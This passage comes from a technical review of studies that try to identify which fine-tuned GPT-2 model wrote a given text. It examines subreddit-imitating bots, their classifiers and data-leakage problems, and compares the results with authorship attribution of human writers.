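Munir and colleagues call this performance lackluster, but it is more than twice the chance level, so the fine-tunes did differ in ways a classifier could use. Diwan and colleagues published a study of 108 fine-tunes a few months later. The two studies share an author, but Diwan and colleagues described the earlier one as work on base models only.

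The convolutional network scored 23 points below fine-tuned XLNet on base models but only 1 point below it here. Since fixed word vectors mostly reflect topic, the fine-tunes probably differ largely in their choice of words. In a preliminary analysis that supports this, Munir and colleagues found that the classifiers' mistakes correlated to some extent with how similar the subreddits' vocabularies were, but they give no figures.

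If vocabulary is the main clue, 57% is surprisingly low for subreddits as different as r/technology and r/relationships. The prompts may explain part of this. Munir and colleagues do not specify whether each fine-tune received prompts from its own subreddit or from any of the four. If the prompts came from any of the four, the r/relationships fine-tune would often have had to continue posts about phones or secret governments, and its text would have shown much less of its own subject. The Middlebury Institute's extremist fine-tunes did not receive mixed prompts, and their topics stayed fairly distinct. If mixed prompts did lower the score, it would be a better measure of style than a score inflated by subject matter.

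Text length could matter too. The fine-tunes' texts were presumably the default 40 to 100 words long, and longer texts had helped with attribution to base models. Munir and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tune test on long texts.

### Why the parent was easier to name than the fine-tune

Munir and colleagues explain the parent's visibility by how fine-tuning works. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they write that fine-tuning is "known to leave the majority of layers unchanged", so the output keeps characteristics of the parent. This would also explain why the fine-tunes were hard to tell apart, because if most of each copy is still the original GPT-2, the copies are mostly identical to each other. But the paper gives no citation or measurement for the claim about layers.

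In early 2021, it was reasonable to believe that fine-tuning left much of the parent model unchanged. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) reported that fine-tuning changed mainly the top few layers of BERT. *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter* (2021) found that GPT-2's internal representations, the numbers a layer produces for each word, stayed very stable. The pattern isn't universal, though. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that XLNet changed drastically, while BERT and ELECTRA, a similar encoder, changed mostly in the top layers.

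Later measurements support a weaker version of the claim. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 and three newer models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then compared each layer's representations before and after. The largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers, or the last one or two in a twelve-layer GPT-2.

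*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the kind Munir and colleagues used, and found that only 6% to 15% of the parameters stayed the same. These models were far larger than GPT-2, but if the finding carries over, fine-tuning leaves hardly any layer unchanged. Most parameters probably change slightly, without much effect on what the earlier layers compute.

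Even the weaker version doesn't show how much the text changes. The last layers turn the model's internal state into word probabilities, so a change confined to them could still alter the writing a great deal. Li and colleagues also found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, so the number of changed layers is a poor guide to how different a fine-tune's output will be. None of these studies fine-tuned a model to write like a subreddit and then looked for traces of the parent in its text.

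Munir and colleagues also compared two decision trees, one trained on text from the original GPT-2 and one on text from a fine-tune. The two most important features were the same in both trees, and several less important ones were similar. The researchers infer that some stylistic traits pass from parent to fine-tune. But a feature is important to a tree when it separates the sources, so if both trees had to separate GPT-2 from the same three other sources, those sources could account for the overlap. For example, if capitals were the most useful feature because GPT's text is lower-case, they would be important in both trees as long as GPT-2 uses capitals before and after fine-tuning, as nearly any English-language model would.

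The parent result has a similar weakness. Of the four base models, only GPT-2 both keeps capitals and was trained purely to continue text from left to right. A classifier could therefore have identified GPT-2 by elimination, because the text had none of the other models' oddities. The experiment does establish that fine-tuning on r/changemyview did not make GPT-2 look much like GPT, XLNet or BART. Testing whether the fine-tune also kept a trait specific to GPT-2 would require a closer rival, such as another left-to-right model trained on similar web pages. Later work made the choice harder. *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models* (Dhanani, 2022) describes an entry in a contest to match twelve fine-tunes with twelve base models, and *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* reports that errors were concentrated among models of the same family.

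Alternatively, both results may simply reflect light fine-tuning. Copies of GPT-2 trained only briefly on r/conspiracy or r/technology will still write much like GPT-2, so the parent would be easy to identify and the fine-tunes hard to tell apart, whatever happened in individual layers. Varying the length of training would test this, but the paper has only one fine-tune per subreddit.

Because each subreddit had only one fine-tune, it is also impossible to tell whether the 57% reflects differences between the models or between their training texts. Two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned separately on r/technology might be indistinguishable, in which case the classifier was identifying the subreddit rather than the model. The test texts also all came from four known sources, in equal numbers.

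## 108 GPT-2 models fine-tuned on subreddits, mid-2021

In August 2021, Diwan and colleagues published a test with 108 fine-tunes of GPT-2, each trained on a different subreddit. Their best classifier identified the right fine-tune for 43.6% of comments, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. With only ten of the fine-tunes as candidates, it was right for 61.7%. Munir and colleagues had reached 57% with four models a few months earlier. Ten candidates should be harder to tell apart than four, so some other difference between the studies must have outweighed the number of candidates.

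### A forum written by bots

The comments came from r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a subreddit where bots write all the posts and comments. In a post titled *What is this?*, its creator described fine-tuning a separate copy of GPT-2 for each subreddit to be imitated, using up to about 500,000 comments from that subreddit, along with the titles, links and text of posts. Diwan and colleagues used 401,214 comments that 108 of these bots posted between June 2019 and January 2020, about 3,700 per bot.

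The bots were fine-tunes of the medium GPT-2, although the paper describes each as "GPT2 small (345 MB)". The creator identified the model as "GPT-2-345M" in a post, and 345 million is the old, mistaken count of the medium model's parameters. The figure cannot be a file size, because the small model takes up about 500 megabytes on disk and the medium one about 1.5 gigabytes.

The creator usually trained each bot for about 20,000 steps on a text file of 80 to 120 megabytes. If each step used one passage of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can process at once, training covered about 20 million tokens, or roughly one pass through the smaller files.

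Markers in the files showed where each text began and ended, whether it was a post, a comment on a post or a reply, and what it replied to. The creator used the same markers to generate threads. A bot started a thread by continuing from the new-post marker. For a comment, the prompt was the post followed by the comment marker, and for a reply, the prompt also included the parent comment. One bot wrote everything in about three quarters of the threads. In most of the others, the creator's program picked a bot at random for each comment, so a bot trained on relationship advice could reply to a post about share prices.

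Diwan and colleagues describe this text as "in the wild" because they had no control over how the bots were made or prompted. However, one person made all the bots, with the same base model, the same software and much the same procedure. The creator's post doesn't list the sampling settings, but if those were also the same, the bots differed only in their fine-tuning texts. This uniformity makes the experiment cleaner but less like a real investigation, where the suspects would have made different choices.

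On 12 January 2020, the forum's creator replaced the separate fine-tunes with a single GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on all the subreddits together. Comments posted after that date under different bot names came from the same model. Diwan and colleagues do not mention the change, although their data extend into that month. If they included all of January and the bots posted at a steady rate, about 8% of the comments came from the shared model, too few to account for the main result. For those comments, the classifier was identifying which subreddit the shared model was imitating, rather than which of 108 models wrote them.

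### How the researchers prepared the comments

Diwan and colleagues converted all comments to lower case, replaced links with a standard tag, discarded comments of five tokens or fewer, and cut any longer than 75 tokens to their first 75. From each bot they took 800 comments to train the classifier, 100 to check its progress and 200 to test it, for a total of 86,400 training comments and 21,600 test comments. Because every bot had the same number of test comments, macro recall equals accuracy.

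They assumed that an investigator would have some sample output from every candidate model, but would not know how the models were trained or prompted, and would not have the fine-tuning texts. The classifiers therefore never saw real comments from the subreddits.

Comments from one thread could end up in both the training and test sets, which is a weakness of the design. The instructions Diwan and colleagues published with their code describe a split by individual comment and do not mention keeping threads together. TuringBench, by contrast, kept all articles with the same headline in the same set.

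The overlap could be large. According to the creator's post, a new thread appeared every 20 to 30 minutes. If that rate held throughout, the average thread had between 23 and 34 comments. About one in five of a bot's comments went into the training set, so a test comment from a single-bot thread of that length would typically have five to seven comments from the same thread in training. Because those comments all responded to the same post, a classifier could learn that a certain bot had written about, say, a lost dog, and recognise other comments about the dog without learning anything general about the bot. Nobody has measured how much this raised the scores, but splitting the data by thread would be an easy way to check.

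### The best classifier

The most accurate of the classifiers combined a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a small convolutional network. Diwan and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They added an output layer to RoBERTa that produced a probability for each of the 108 bots, and trained the encoder on the labelled comments.
2. They ran every comment through the trained encoder and kept the 768 numbers from its second-to-last layer.
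3. They rescaled these numbers to lie between −3 and 3.
4. They trained a convolutional network to name the bot from the rescaled numbers. It looks for patterns in short runs of two or three neighbouring numbers, then combines what it finds into 108 new probabilities.

Using a convolutional network for the last step is a little strange, because the 768 numbers have no meaningful order. Such networks suit data in which neighbouring values are related, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of a picture. There is no obvious reason for one to help here, and it hardly did. RoBERTa with an ordinary output layer had a recall of 42.3%, 1.3 points lower than with the convolutional network. Naive Bayes, a very simple method that treats the 768 numbers as unrelated to each other, had a recall of 41.5% and slightly higher precision than the convolutional network, 47.7% against 46.0%.

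The choice of features mattered much more. The table gives the classifier with the highest recall for each set of features.

| Features | Classifier | Macro precision | Macro recall | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Convolutional network | 46.0% | 43.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Convolutional network | 44.6% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
| RoBERTa, original | Feed-forward network | 44.0% | 34.8% | 62.5% |
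| GPT-2, original | Feed-forward network | 44.9% | 29.0% | 56.9% |
| GloVe word vectors | Feed-forward network | 29.7% | 27.2% | 54.1% |
| Writeprints | Support vector machine | 19.3% | 16.3% | 44.8% |
| GLTR | Support vector machine | 7.3% | 7.0% | 13.1% |
| None (random guessing) | | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning the encoder on the bots' comments raised recall by 9 points for RoBERTa and 13 for GPT-2 but hardly changed precision. To see what the encoders had learned, Diwan and colleagues plotted some bots' comments in two dimensions, with comments close together if the encoder gave them similar numbers. Fine-tuning made the groups tighter and further apart. The clearest group was r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky share trading with its own slang, and r/science lay near r/askscience. The groups follow subject matter, although topic can't be separated from accompanying style in these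 plots.

Writeprints did poorly, though 17 times better than chance. Most of its features are frequencies, and 75 tokens are too few to estimate how often someone uses "of" or misspells a word. If the researchers computed the features after converting the comments to lower case, they also lost information about how often capitals appear. Random forests also did badly. The best one had a recall of 36.8%, even with the fine-tuned RoBERTa's numbers as input. A random forest was the best method in Uchendu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, but those texts were whole news articles from generators with very different styles.

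### Letting the classifier decline to answer

At 43.6% recall, more than half of the attributions are wrong, so Diwan and colleagues had the classifier give no answer when the gap statistic was too small. They took this method from *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012), which used confidence estimates to raise precision from 20% to over 80% among 100,000 human authors, but halved recall.

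For the GPT-2 bots, precision rose from 46% to 87% and recall fell from 43% to 27%. These are micro figures, calculated over all comments pooled together rather than averaged over bots. At 87% precision and 27% recall, the classifier attributed about 31% of the comments to a bot. The next table gives approximate counts of test comments.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 9,400 | 12,200 | 0 |
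| Answers only when the gap is large | 5,800 | 900 | 14,900 |

The classifier gave up 3,600 correct answers and avoided 11,300 wrong ones. Its probabilities are therefore informative, since it is usually right when it assigns one bot a high probability. The reported starting values of 46% micro precision and 43% micro recall can't both be right, because the two are equal when a classifier answers every time. The 46% is presumably the macro precision from the main results, and the true starting point would be about 44%.

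Macro precision, which counts every bot equally, rose less, to 81%. The lower figure suggests that confident answers were less reliable for some bots than for others, and that the classifier answered most often for bots that were easy to identify. Anyone attributing text to a particular bot would need the precision for that bot, but the paper gives only averages.

Even 87% is low for an automatic system. In its August 2019 update on GPT-2, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. That estimate was for telling machine text from human text on a large scale, and an investigator who uses attribution only as a lead could accept much less. The 87% also depends on every text coming from one of the 108 candidate models. Diwan and colleagues left incomplete candidate lists to future work, so the experiment did not measure how often the classifier would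 decline to answer for text from any other model.

### More training text and fewer candidates

Diwan and colleagues also varied the number of training comments per bot from 50 to 800. Performance stopped improving at around 400, so more text from the same bots would probably not have helped this classifier much. Many of the remaining errors may come from test comments that almost any bot could have written, such as one that only thanks someone for a helpful answer.

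Attribution was less accurate with more candidates. Precision fell from 63.0% with ten bots to 46.0% with 108, and recall fell from 61.7% to 43.6%. Chance fell proportionally more, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 108, so recall rose from about 6 times chance to about 47 times.

One explanation is that most of the added bots were easy to rule out. A comment about share prices has a few plausible sources among the 108 bots, and adding bots trained on cooking or football would hardly change that. The top-10 accuracy of 69.7% fits this explanation, because it means the classifier could usually narrow 108 candidates to ten without excluding the right one. If so, the difficulty of attribution depends on the number of similar candidates rather than the total number. A thousand fine-tunes on different subjects might be easier to tell apart than twenty on the same subject, but this study has no group of bots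 trained on the same subject with which to test that.

### Why word probabilities did not identify the bots

GLTR features, designed for detection, were almost useless for attribution. Diwan and colleagues used the original BERT and GPT-2 to compute the average probability of the words in each comment and count how many fell into each of ten ranges of rank, from the top-ranked word to words outside the top 1,000. They attribute the poor results to fine-tunes of one base model having similar word probabilities, perhaps because pre-training affects these more than fine-tuning does.

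Another reason for the poor result is that the features discard the words themselves. Suppose one bot writes "puts", an options-trading term, and another writes "enzyme", and the reference model ranked each word 300th where it appeared. A reader could tell the two comments apart, but each word adds one to the count of words ranked from 251 to 500. Two bots with very different vocabularies could therefore produce the same counts, so the poor result does not show that fine-tuning had little effect on the bots' probabilities.

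Word probabilities can be much more useful if the reference models are the candidates themselves. Suppose that an investigator has all 108 models and knows the prompt and the sampling settings. Each model $i$ then gives the comment $x$ a probability $P_i(x)$, the product over its tokens. If all the bots write equally often, Bayes' rule gives the probability that bot $i$ wrote the comment:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{P_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{108} P_j(x)}$$

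A classifier that always picks the bot with the highest value achieves the best average accuracy possible from the comment and prompt alone.

Diwan and colleagues did not have the bots' models, so they made substitutes by fine-tuning a separate BERT and GPT-2 on each bot's training comments. They expected the substitutes for r/wallstreetbets, for example, to give that bot's comments higher probabilities than the other substitutes did. They then computed GLTR features with all the substitutes and trained a recurrent network on them to identify the bot. With five bots, precision and recall were only about 33%, against a chance level of 20%. They did not extend the method to all 108 bots because the results were poor and training 108 pairs of models would have taken a lot of compute.

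The trial was a weak test of the idea. Each substitute trained on at most 800 comments of 75 tokens (60,000 tokens in total), while the bots had trained on files a few hundred times larger. The researchers also trained the substitutes to fill in hidden words, which suits BERT but not GPT-2, since GPT-2 predicts each word only from those before it. They then reduced the probabilities to GLTR features, whereas the formula compares the totals directly.

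Reusing the training data may have caused a more serious problem. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fine-tuned the substitutes on the training set and then used them to compute features for the same set. A model gives unusually high probabilities to text it was trained on, so the right substitute would have stood out clearly on the training comments. The recurrent network could have learned to rely on that difference, which would have been much smaller on the test comments. Training the network on comments held back from fine-tuning would have avoided this. Later researchers had more success with likelihoods on newer models.

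### The bots' vocabulary

Before training any classifier, Diwan and colleagues compared 1,000 comments by each bot with 1,000 real comments from the subreddit it imitated. Bots tended to write longer comments if their subreddits had longer comments. Across the 108 pairs, the correlation between bot and real comments was above 0.83 for the average numbers of words and sentences and for how much each varied, 0.84 for readability, and 0.76 for vocabulary size. The bots used fewer different words than people did, and their text scored as harder to read, with a grade level of 16.8 against 11.5 on a formula based on word and sentence length.

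The researchers then measured how many words two sets of comments had in common. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Each bot shared much more vocabulary with its own subreddit than with other subreddits. But the bots' vocabularies also overlapped with each other more than the subreddits' did. Diwan and colleagues concluded that a bot's vocabulary combines words from its fine-tuning texts with words from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

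This is plausible, and it would help to explain why fine-tunes are hard to tell apart. All the bots started with the same probabilities, and where fine-tuning changed these little, they would have kept choosing the same words. However, the bots' smaller vocabularies could produce the same pattern. Suppose that two subreddits use 5,000 different words each, 2,000 of them in common. Their similarity is 2,000 divided by the 8,000 different words they use between them, or 25%. If each bot drops 1,000 rare words that the other subreddit does not use, the bots have 4,000 words each and the same 2,000 in common. Their similarity rises to 33%, although neither bot has added any words from its base model.

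Top-k and nucleus sampling can also increase the overlap between bots, because they remove improbable words, and a subreddit's rare words are often the ones that set it apart. The mixed threads could have increased it too, since bots that reply to the same post will use some of its words. A comparison with text from the original GPT-2 would help separate these explanations. Words that a bot inherited from that model should be common in the model's output, absent from the real subreddit and present in the bot's comments. Diwan and colleagues did not include the original model, so the higher overlap is at best suggestive evidence of its influence.

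The classifiers identified bots from comments of at most 75 tokens at 47 times the chance level. Traits that all the bots inherited equally from GPT-2 could not have helped, so the fine-tuning texts must have left substantial differences between the bots despite their shared base model.

### Why ten bots were easier than four

Diwan and colleagues scored 61.7% with ten candidates and would presumably have scored higher with four, so the gap between their result and the 57% result with four candidates is effectively larger than 4.7 points. Between 108 bots and ten, their recall rose by about 5 points each time the number of candidates halved. At that rate, it would be about 69% with four. It could well be higher, since recall has to reach 100% with a single candidate and this rate would bring it only to about 79%. The difference to be explained is therefore probably 12 points or more.

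| | Munir and colleagues | Diwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 4 | 108, or a subset of 10 |
| Base model | GPT-2, size not given | GPT-2, 355 million parameters |
| Fine-tuning texts | 261,000 to 458,000 posts and comments each | Up to about 500,000 comments each, plus posts |
| Length of fine-tuning | Not given | About 20,000 steps |
| Prompts | Random subreddit posts | Bots' own threads, mostly by a single bot |
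| Length of test texts | 40 to 100 words by default | 6 to 75 tokens |
| Texts per fine-tune for the classifier | 10,000, including test texts | 800, plus 100 for validation and 200 for testing |
| Best encoder | XLNet, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
| Best accuracy | 57% of 4 | 61.7% of 10, 43.6% of 108 |

Some of these differences make the gap harder to explain, because Munir and colleagues had fewer candidates, longer texts and far more training examples, all of which should have helped them.

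The classifier is also an unlikely explanation. RoBERTa may suit Reddit comments better than XLNet does, but the same XLNet set-up identified base models with 96% accuracy, so it was not generally broken. The fine-tuned GPT-2 encoder, however, identified the source of only 29% of texts from four fine-tunes in the earlier study, compared with 42% from 108 in the later one. This strengthens the suspicion that Munir and colleagues set it up incorrectly. Such a mistake would not affect the 57%, which came from XLNet.

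The choice of subreddits could have made the larger set harder or easier to attribute. Munir and colleagues chose four that differed in content and manner, while the 108 included similar ones such as r/askmen and r/askwomen, which should have made the larger set harder. But some of the four were also alike. People argue about politics and much else on both r/conspiracy and r/changemyview, and r/technology can overlap with either. The 108 also included forums with unmistakable jargon, such as r/wallstreetbets. Diwan and colleagues do not name the ten bots in their smaller test, so it is impossible to tell whether those were easy to tell apart. Scores for several random sets of four, or for the bots trained on the same subreddits as the earlier four, would settle whether the choice mattered.

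Lighter fine-tuning could also have made the four models harder to distinguish. The correlations in length and vocabulary show that the 108 bots had learned a lot from their subreddits, but Munir and colleagues report no such comparison with real comments for the four models. Neither study varied the amount of fine-tuning.

The prompts seem the most likely reason for the difference. When one bot writes a whole thread, its prompts are in exactly the format it was trained on, and its comments keep returning to the subject of its own post. The r/wallstreetbets bot, for example, mostly writes about shares. The four models in the earlier study would have lacked this advantage if their prompts came from all four subreddits. Training and test comments also shared threads, which would have widened the difference further.

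The forum's data could test this, because bots in the mixed threads had to respond to posts by other bots. If prompts explain the difference, accuracy should be much lower on comments from mixed threads than from single-bot threads. Diwan and colleagues pooled the two kinds of thread and report no separate scores.

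## Fine-tunes compared with human authors under the same classifiers

The scores of 57% for four fine-tunes and 43.6% for 108 are hard to judge without knowing how well the same classifiers would identify human authors. Jones, Nurse and Li (2022) came closest to a direct comparison in *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on each of 200 people's posts, then ran the real and generated posts through the same classifiers. On blogs, the generated posts were nearly as easy to trace to the right person as the real ones.

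### One GPT-2 for each person

Half of the 200 people were bloggers and half were Twitter users. For each person, Jones and colleagues sampled 300 posts, fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 to 250 of them, and generated 100 new posts. The only prompt was the marker that opened every post in the fine-tuning data, so it did not influence the topic. The generated blog posts averaged about 100 words and the tweets about 14.

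In each of 20 trials, the classifiers chose among five authors, so chance is 20%. The encoder BERT reached an F1 of 0.86 when trained and tested on real blog posts. A random forest reached 0.76 and a support vector machine 0.75, both using 791 stylometric features and short strings of words and characters. On real tweets, BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets, did best with an F1 of 0.80.

Jones and colleagues then gave these classifiers the generated posts and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person GPT-2 had imitated. On blogs, BERT and the random forest both scored 0.8 or more, even when GPT-2 had trained on only 50 posts. Both did clearly worse on tweets.

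The random forest did better on imitations of the bloggers than on their real posts, probably because the classifiers and GPT-2 had trained on many of the same posts. If GPT-2 had partly memorised those posts, its output would closely resemble the classifier's training data. The number of generated posts that had to be discarded suggests that it had. The researchers removed any that exactly copied a real post or another generated one, along with any under five words. This left only 58 of the 100 posts generated per author when GPT-2 had trained on 50 blog posts, and about 78 when it had trained on 250.

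They also tried removing near copies, which they found by counting the edits needed to turn a generated post into a real one. This made little difference on blogs but lowered the scores on tweets. Because the check compares whole posts, it would miss a generated post made from pieces of several real ones.

A fairer test used one set of real posts for GPT-2 and another for the classifiers. The last column of the table shows the share of each classifier's advantage over chance on real posts that remained on generated posts. For BERT on blogs, for example, it is (0.77 − 0.20) / (0.86 − 0.20).

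| Posts | Classifier | F1 on real posts | F1 on generated posts | Advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | BERT | 0.86 | 0.77 | 86% |
| Blogs | Random forest | 0.76 | 0.70 | 89% |
| Twitter | BERTweet | 0.80 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Twitter | BERT | 0.78 | 0.62 | 72% |
| Twitter | Random forest | 0.71 | 0.53 | 65% |

A model fine-tuned on one blogger therefore reproduces most of the features these classifiers use to recognise that blogger. The loss is similar to what Manjavacas and colleagues found with neural imitations of Latin authors. The loss was larger for tweets, except with BERTweet. Part of the loss for tweets may come from the training data, because Jones and colleagues had only 250 unused tweets per person to train the classifiers, instead of 300.

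The support vector machine scored only about 0.4 on the generated blog posts when its training posts overlapped with GPT-2's. Jones and colleagues suggest that this classifier may be harder to deceive. But the random forest did well with the same kinds of features, so the features must have contained the authors' habits, and one classifier's low score is weak evidence that a fine-tune has lost its author's style. If all generated posts differ from real ones in the same way, a linear support vector machine's weighted totals shift in the same way for every post, and it can assign many posts to the same wrong author. A random forest only uses whether a feature is above or below a threshold, which might make it less sensitive to such a shift.

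Unlike the classifiers in the two 2021 studies, none of these were trained on generated posts. A classifier that was would probably score above 0.77, because its training and test text would both be generated. If so, fine-tunes on five bloggers are about as easy to tell apart as the five bloggers themselves.

Jones and colleagues' models also seem much easier to tell apart than Munir and colleagues' four subreddit models, although the texts were of similar length. Prompts from other subreddits may have lowered Munir and colleagues' score, whereas Jones and colleagues' models all started from the same neutral marker. The difference could also come from training, since Jones and colleagues' models each imitated one person rather than a whole forum and probably went over the same text many times, with 500 training steps on at most 250 posts.

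### Human authors at similar scales

Studies of human authors have used far more than five candidates. Narayanan and colleagues used 100,000 bloggers. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan's account of the work, describes removing three posts from a blog and having a classifier name the blog they came from. The classifier's first guess was right 20% of the time, 20,000 times the chance level, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, rather than the average of 20, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%.

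Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2016), in *Character-level and Multi-channel Convolutional Neural Networks for Large-scale Authorship Attribution*, tested classifiers on emails, film reviews, blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. The Reddit data is the most useful here because the comments are short and all come from r/gaming, so the commenters wrote about roughly the same subject. The best classifier was a convolutional network that took single characters as input.

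More recent scores come from *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022), which introduced Valla, a benchmark with fixed training and test sets built from existing collections. A classifier using counts of short strings beat BERT on five of Valla's seven attribution tasks, with an average accuracy of 76.5% against 66.7%. BERT did better where each author had a lot of text, and the record scores for bloggers and film reviewers in the table below are BERT's.

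| Source of the texts | Candidates | Text length | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tunes on subreddits (Munir and colleagues) | 4 | 40 to 100 words | 57% |
| GPT-2 fine-tunes on bloggers (Jones and colleagues) | 5 | About 100 words | F1 0.77 |
| Bloggers (Jones and colleagues) | 5 | Not given | F1 0.86 |
| GPT-2 fine-tunes on subreddits (Diwan and colleagues) | 10 | 6 to 75 tokens | 61.7% |
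| Users of r/gaming (Ruder and colleagues) | 10 | Median 31 tokens | 58.8% |
| Users of r/gaming (Ruder and colleagues) | 50 | Median 31 tokens | 37.2% |
| Bloggers (Ruder and colleagues) | 50 | Median 440 tokens | 49.4% |
| Bloggers (Tyo and colleagues) | 50 | Mean 122 words | 75.0% |
| Film reviewers (Tyo and colleagues) | 62 | Mean 349 words | 98.8% |
| GPT-2 fine-tunes on subreddits (Diwan and colleagues) | 108 | 6 to 75 tokens | 43.6% |
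| Bloggers (Narayanan and colleagues) | 100,000 | Three blog posts | 20% |

The fairest comparison between studies is between the ten subreddit bots and the ten r/gaming users, because both sets consist of short Reddit comments. The scores are close, at 61.7% for the bots and 58.8% for the users. The gap is probably wider with 50 candidates. The bots' recall fell by about 5 points each time the number of candidates doubled, which would put it at about 49% for 50 bots, while the users' score fell to 37.2%.

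The bots were easier to tell apart because they wrote about different subjects, whereas any r/gaming user might have written a comment about a new console. The classifier used on the bots was also stronger: it was a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 2021, while the one used on the human authors was a 2016 network that wasn't built on a language model. The bots' comments may also have been longer on average.

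The human scores benefited because Ruder and colleagues picked the most prolific users and left the numbers of comments unequal, which let a classifier gain by favouring whoever wrote most. On balance, the bots' lead still looks small for models trained on different forums. Ten bots that all imitated users of one forum would probably have been harder to tell apart than ten real users.

The rows for bloggers and film reviewers are a poor match for the 108 bots because the people wrote longer texts. Scores also vary widely between studies. Ruder and colleagues and Tyo and colleagues both attributed posts to 50 prolific bloggers from the same collection, yet their best scores differ by about 26 points. Better classifiers may explain some of that gap, but Tyo and colleagues also point out that papers choose the "top" 50 bloggers in different ways, often without explanation, and they found about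 160,000 exact duplicates in the raw collection. A difference of a few points between a study of people and a study of fine-tunes therefore means very little.

On the tweets that Ruder and colleagues collected, the best classifier identified which of 50 authors wrote a tweet with 86.8% accuracy, even though the median tweet was 19 tokens long. This score is misleading because the authors were celebrities and other influential users who often repeated the same messages, and the classifier could use the hashtags and account names in their tweets.

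### Recognising people with fine-tunes

Fine-tunes can also serve as the classifier. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each candidate author's known writing. To attribute a new text $x$ of $n$ tokens, they computed its perplexity under each author's model:

$$\text{PPL}_i(x) = P_i(x)^{-1/n}$$

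They then named the author whose model gave the lowest perplexity. Since $n$ is the same for every candidate, this is also the model that gives the text the highest probability. Choosing this way is the same as applying Bayes' rule with all authors equally likely, except that the models only approximate how the people write.

| Texts | Authors | One GPT-2 per author | Counts of short strings | BERT |
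|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 83.6% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| News agency reports | 50 | 74.9% | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Guardian articles | 13 | 94.5% | 100% | 84.2% |
| Film reviews | 62 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The method beat the other two on blogs and film reviews, where each author had the most training text. On blogs, its top five candidates included the right author in 93% of cases. Accuracy for individual bloggers ranged from 39% to 99.5%, and the easiest blogger to identify wrote some of the shortest posts, averaging 79 tokens. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for any one author, and the same may be true of fine-tunes.

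These posts were longer than the benchmark's mean of 122 words suggests. Based on the counts that Huang and colleagues list for each blogger, they averaged about 220 tokens. That is nearly three times the length of the longest comments that Diwan and colleagues used, which is another reason not to compare 83.6% with 43.6%.

Huang and colleagues succeeded with 50 people, while Diwan and colleagues reached 33% with five bots using a similar idea. Huang and colleagues had more training text for each model, about 150,000 tokens per blogger on average, and avoided the other weaknesses of the earlier trial. That trial therefore probably failed because of its design, not because the bots were too similar.

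Earlier versions of the method also did worse on human authors. One in Tyo and colleagues' benchmark used BERT and reached 69.3% on the same blogs. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a variant with one BERT or RoBERTa model per author. It corrects each model's perplexity by its average on a neutral set of texts, because otherwise a model that gave low perplexity to every text would be chosen too often. Huang and colleagues used no such correction. All their models started as the same GPT-2 and had the same training settings, which may be why they didn't need it.

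*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a GPT-2 from scratch on each author's books, so the models have no web text in common. In both versions, adding a candidate requires training only one new model, whereas an ordinary classifier has to be retrained on all candidates.

Huang and colleagues' results show that a fine-tune's probabilities differ enough from those of the other fine-tunes to identify one person among 50, but not that the fine-tune's output would be equally easy to identify. Some of the word choices in that output are common to all copies of GPT-2, which makes the author's own patterns harder to detect. The lower scores on generated posts in Jones and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues used their 50 models only to score text. Using the same models to generate posts and then score them would allow a comparison of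 fine-tunes and people with the same candidates and method.

### Subject and style

Diwan and colleagues reported no attribution test on human text, though they had enough Reddit data to compare it directly with the bots' text. They had 1,000 real comments from each of the 108 subreddits and used 1,100 from each bot.

Such a test would train the RoBERTa classifier to assign real comments to subreddits. If it scored close to 43.6%, the bots would be about as distinctive as the forums they imitate. A higher score would mean that fine-tuning had lost some of the differences between forums, and the bots' more similar vocabularies may be a sign of this. A lower score would suggest that the bots exaggerate what is typical of each forum, or that the classifier did better on the bots because it had seen comments from the same threads in training, which would seldom happen with randomly sampled real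 comments.

Even this test would not measure one person's style, because a subreddit has many authors and what they share is mostly a subject. Authorship research offers better evidence on how much a score depends on subject.

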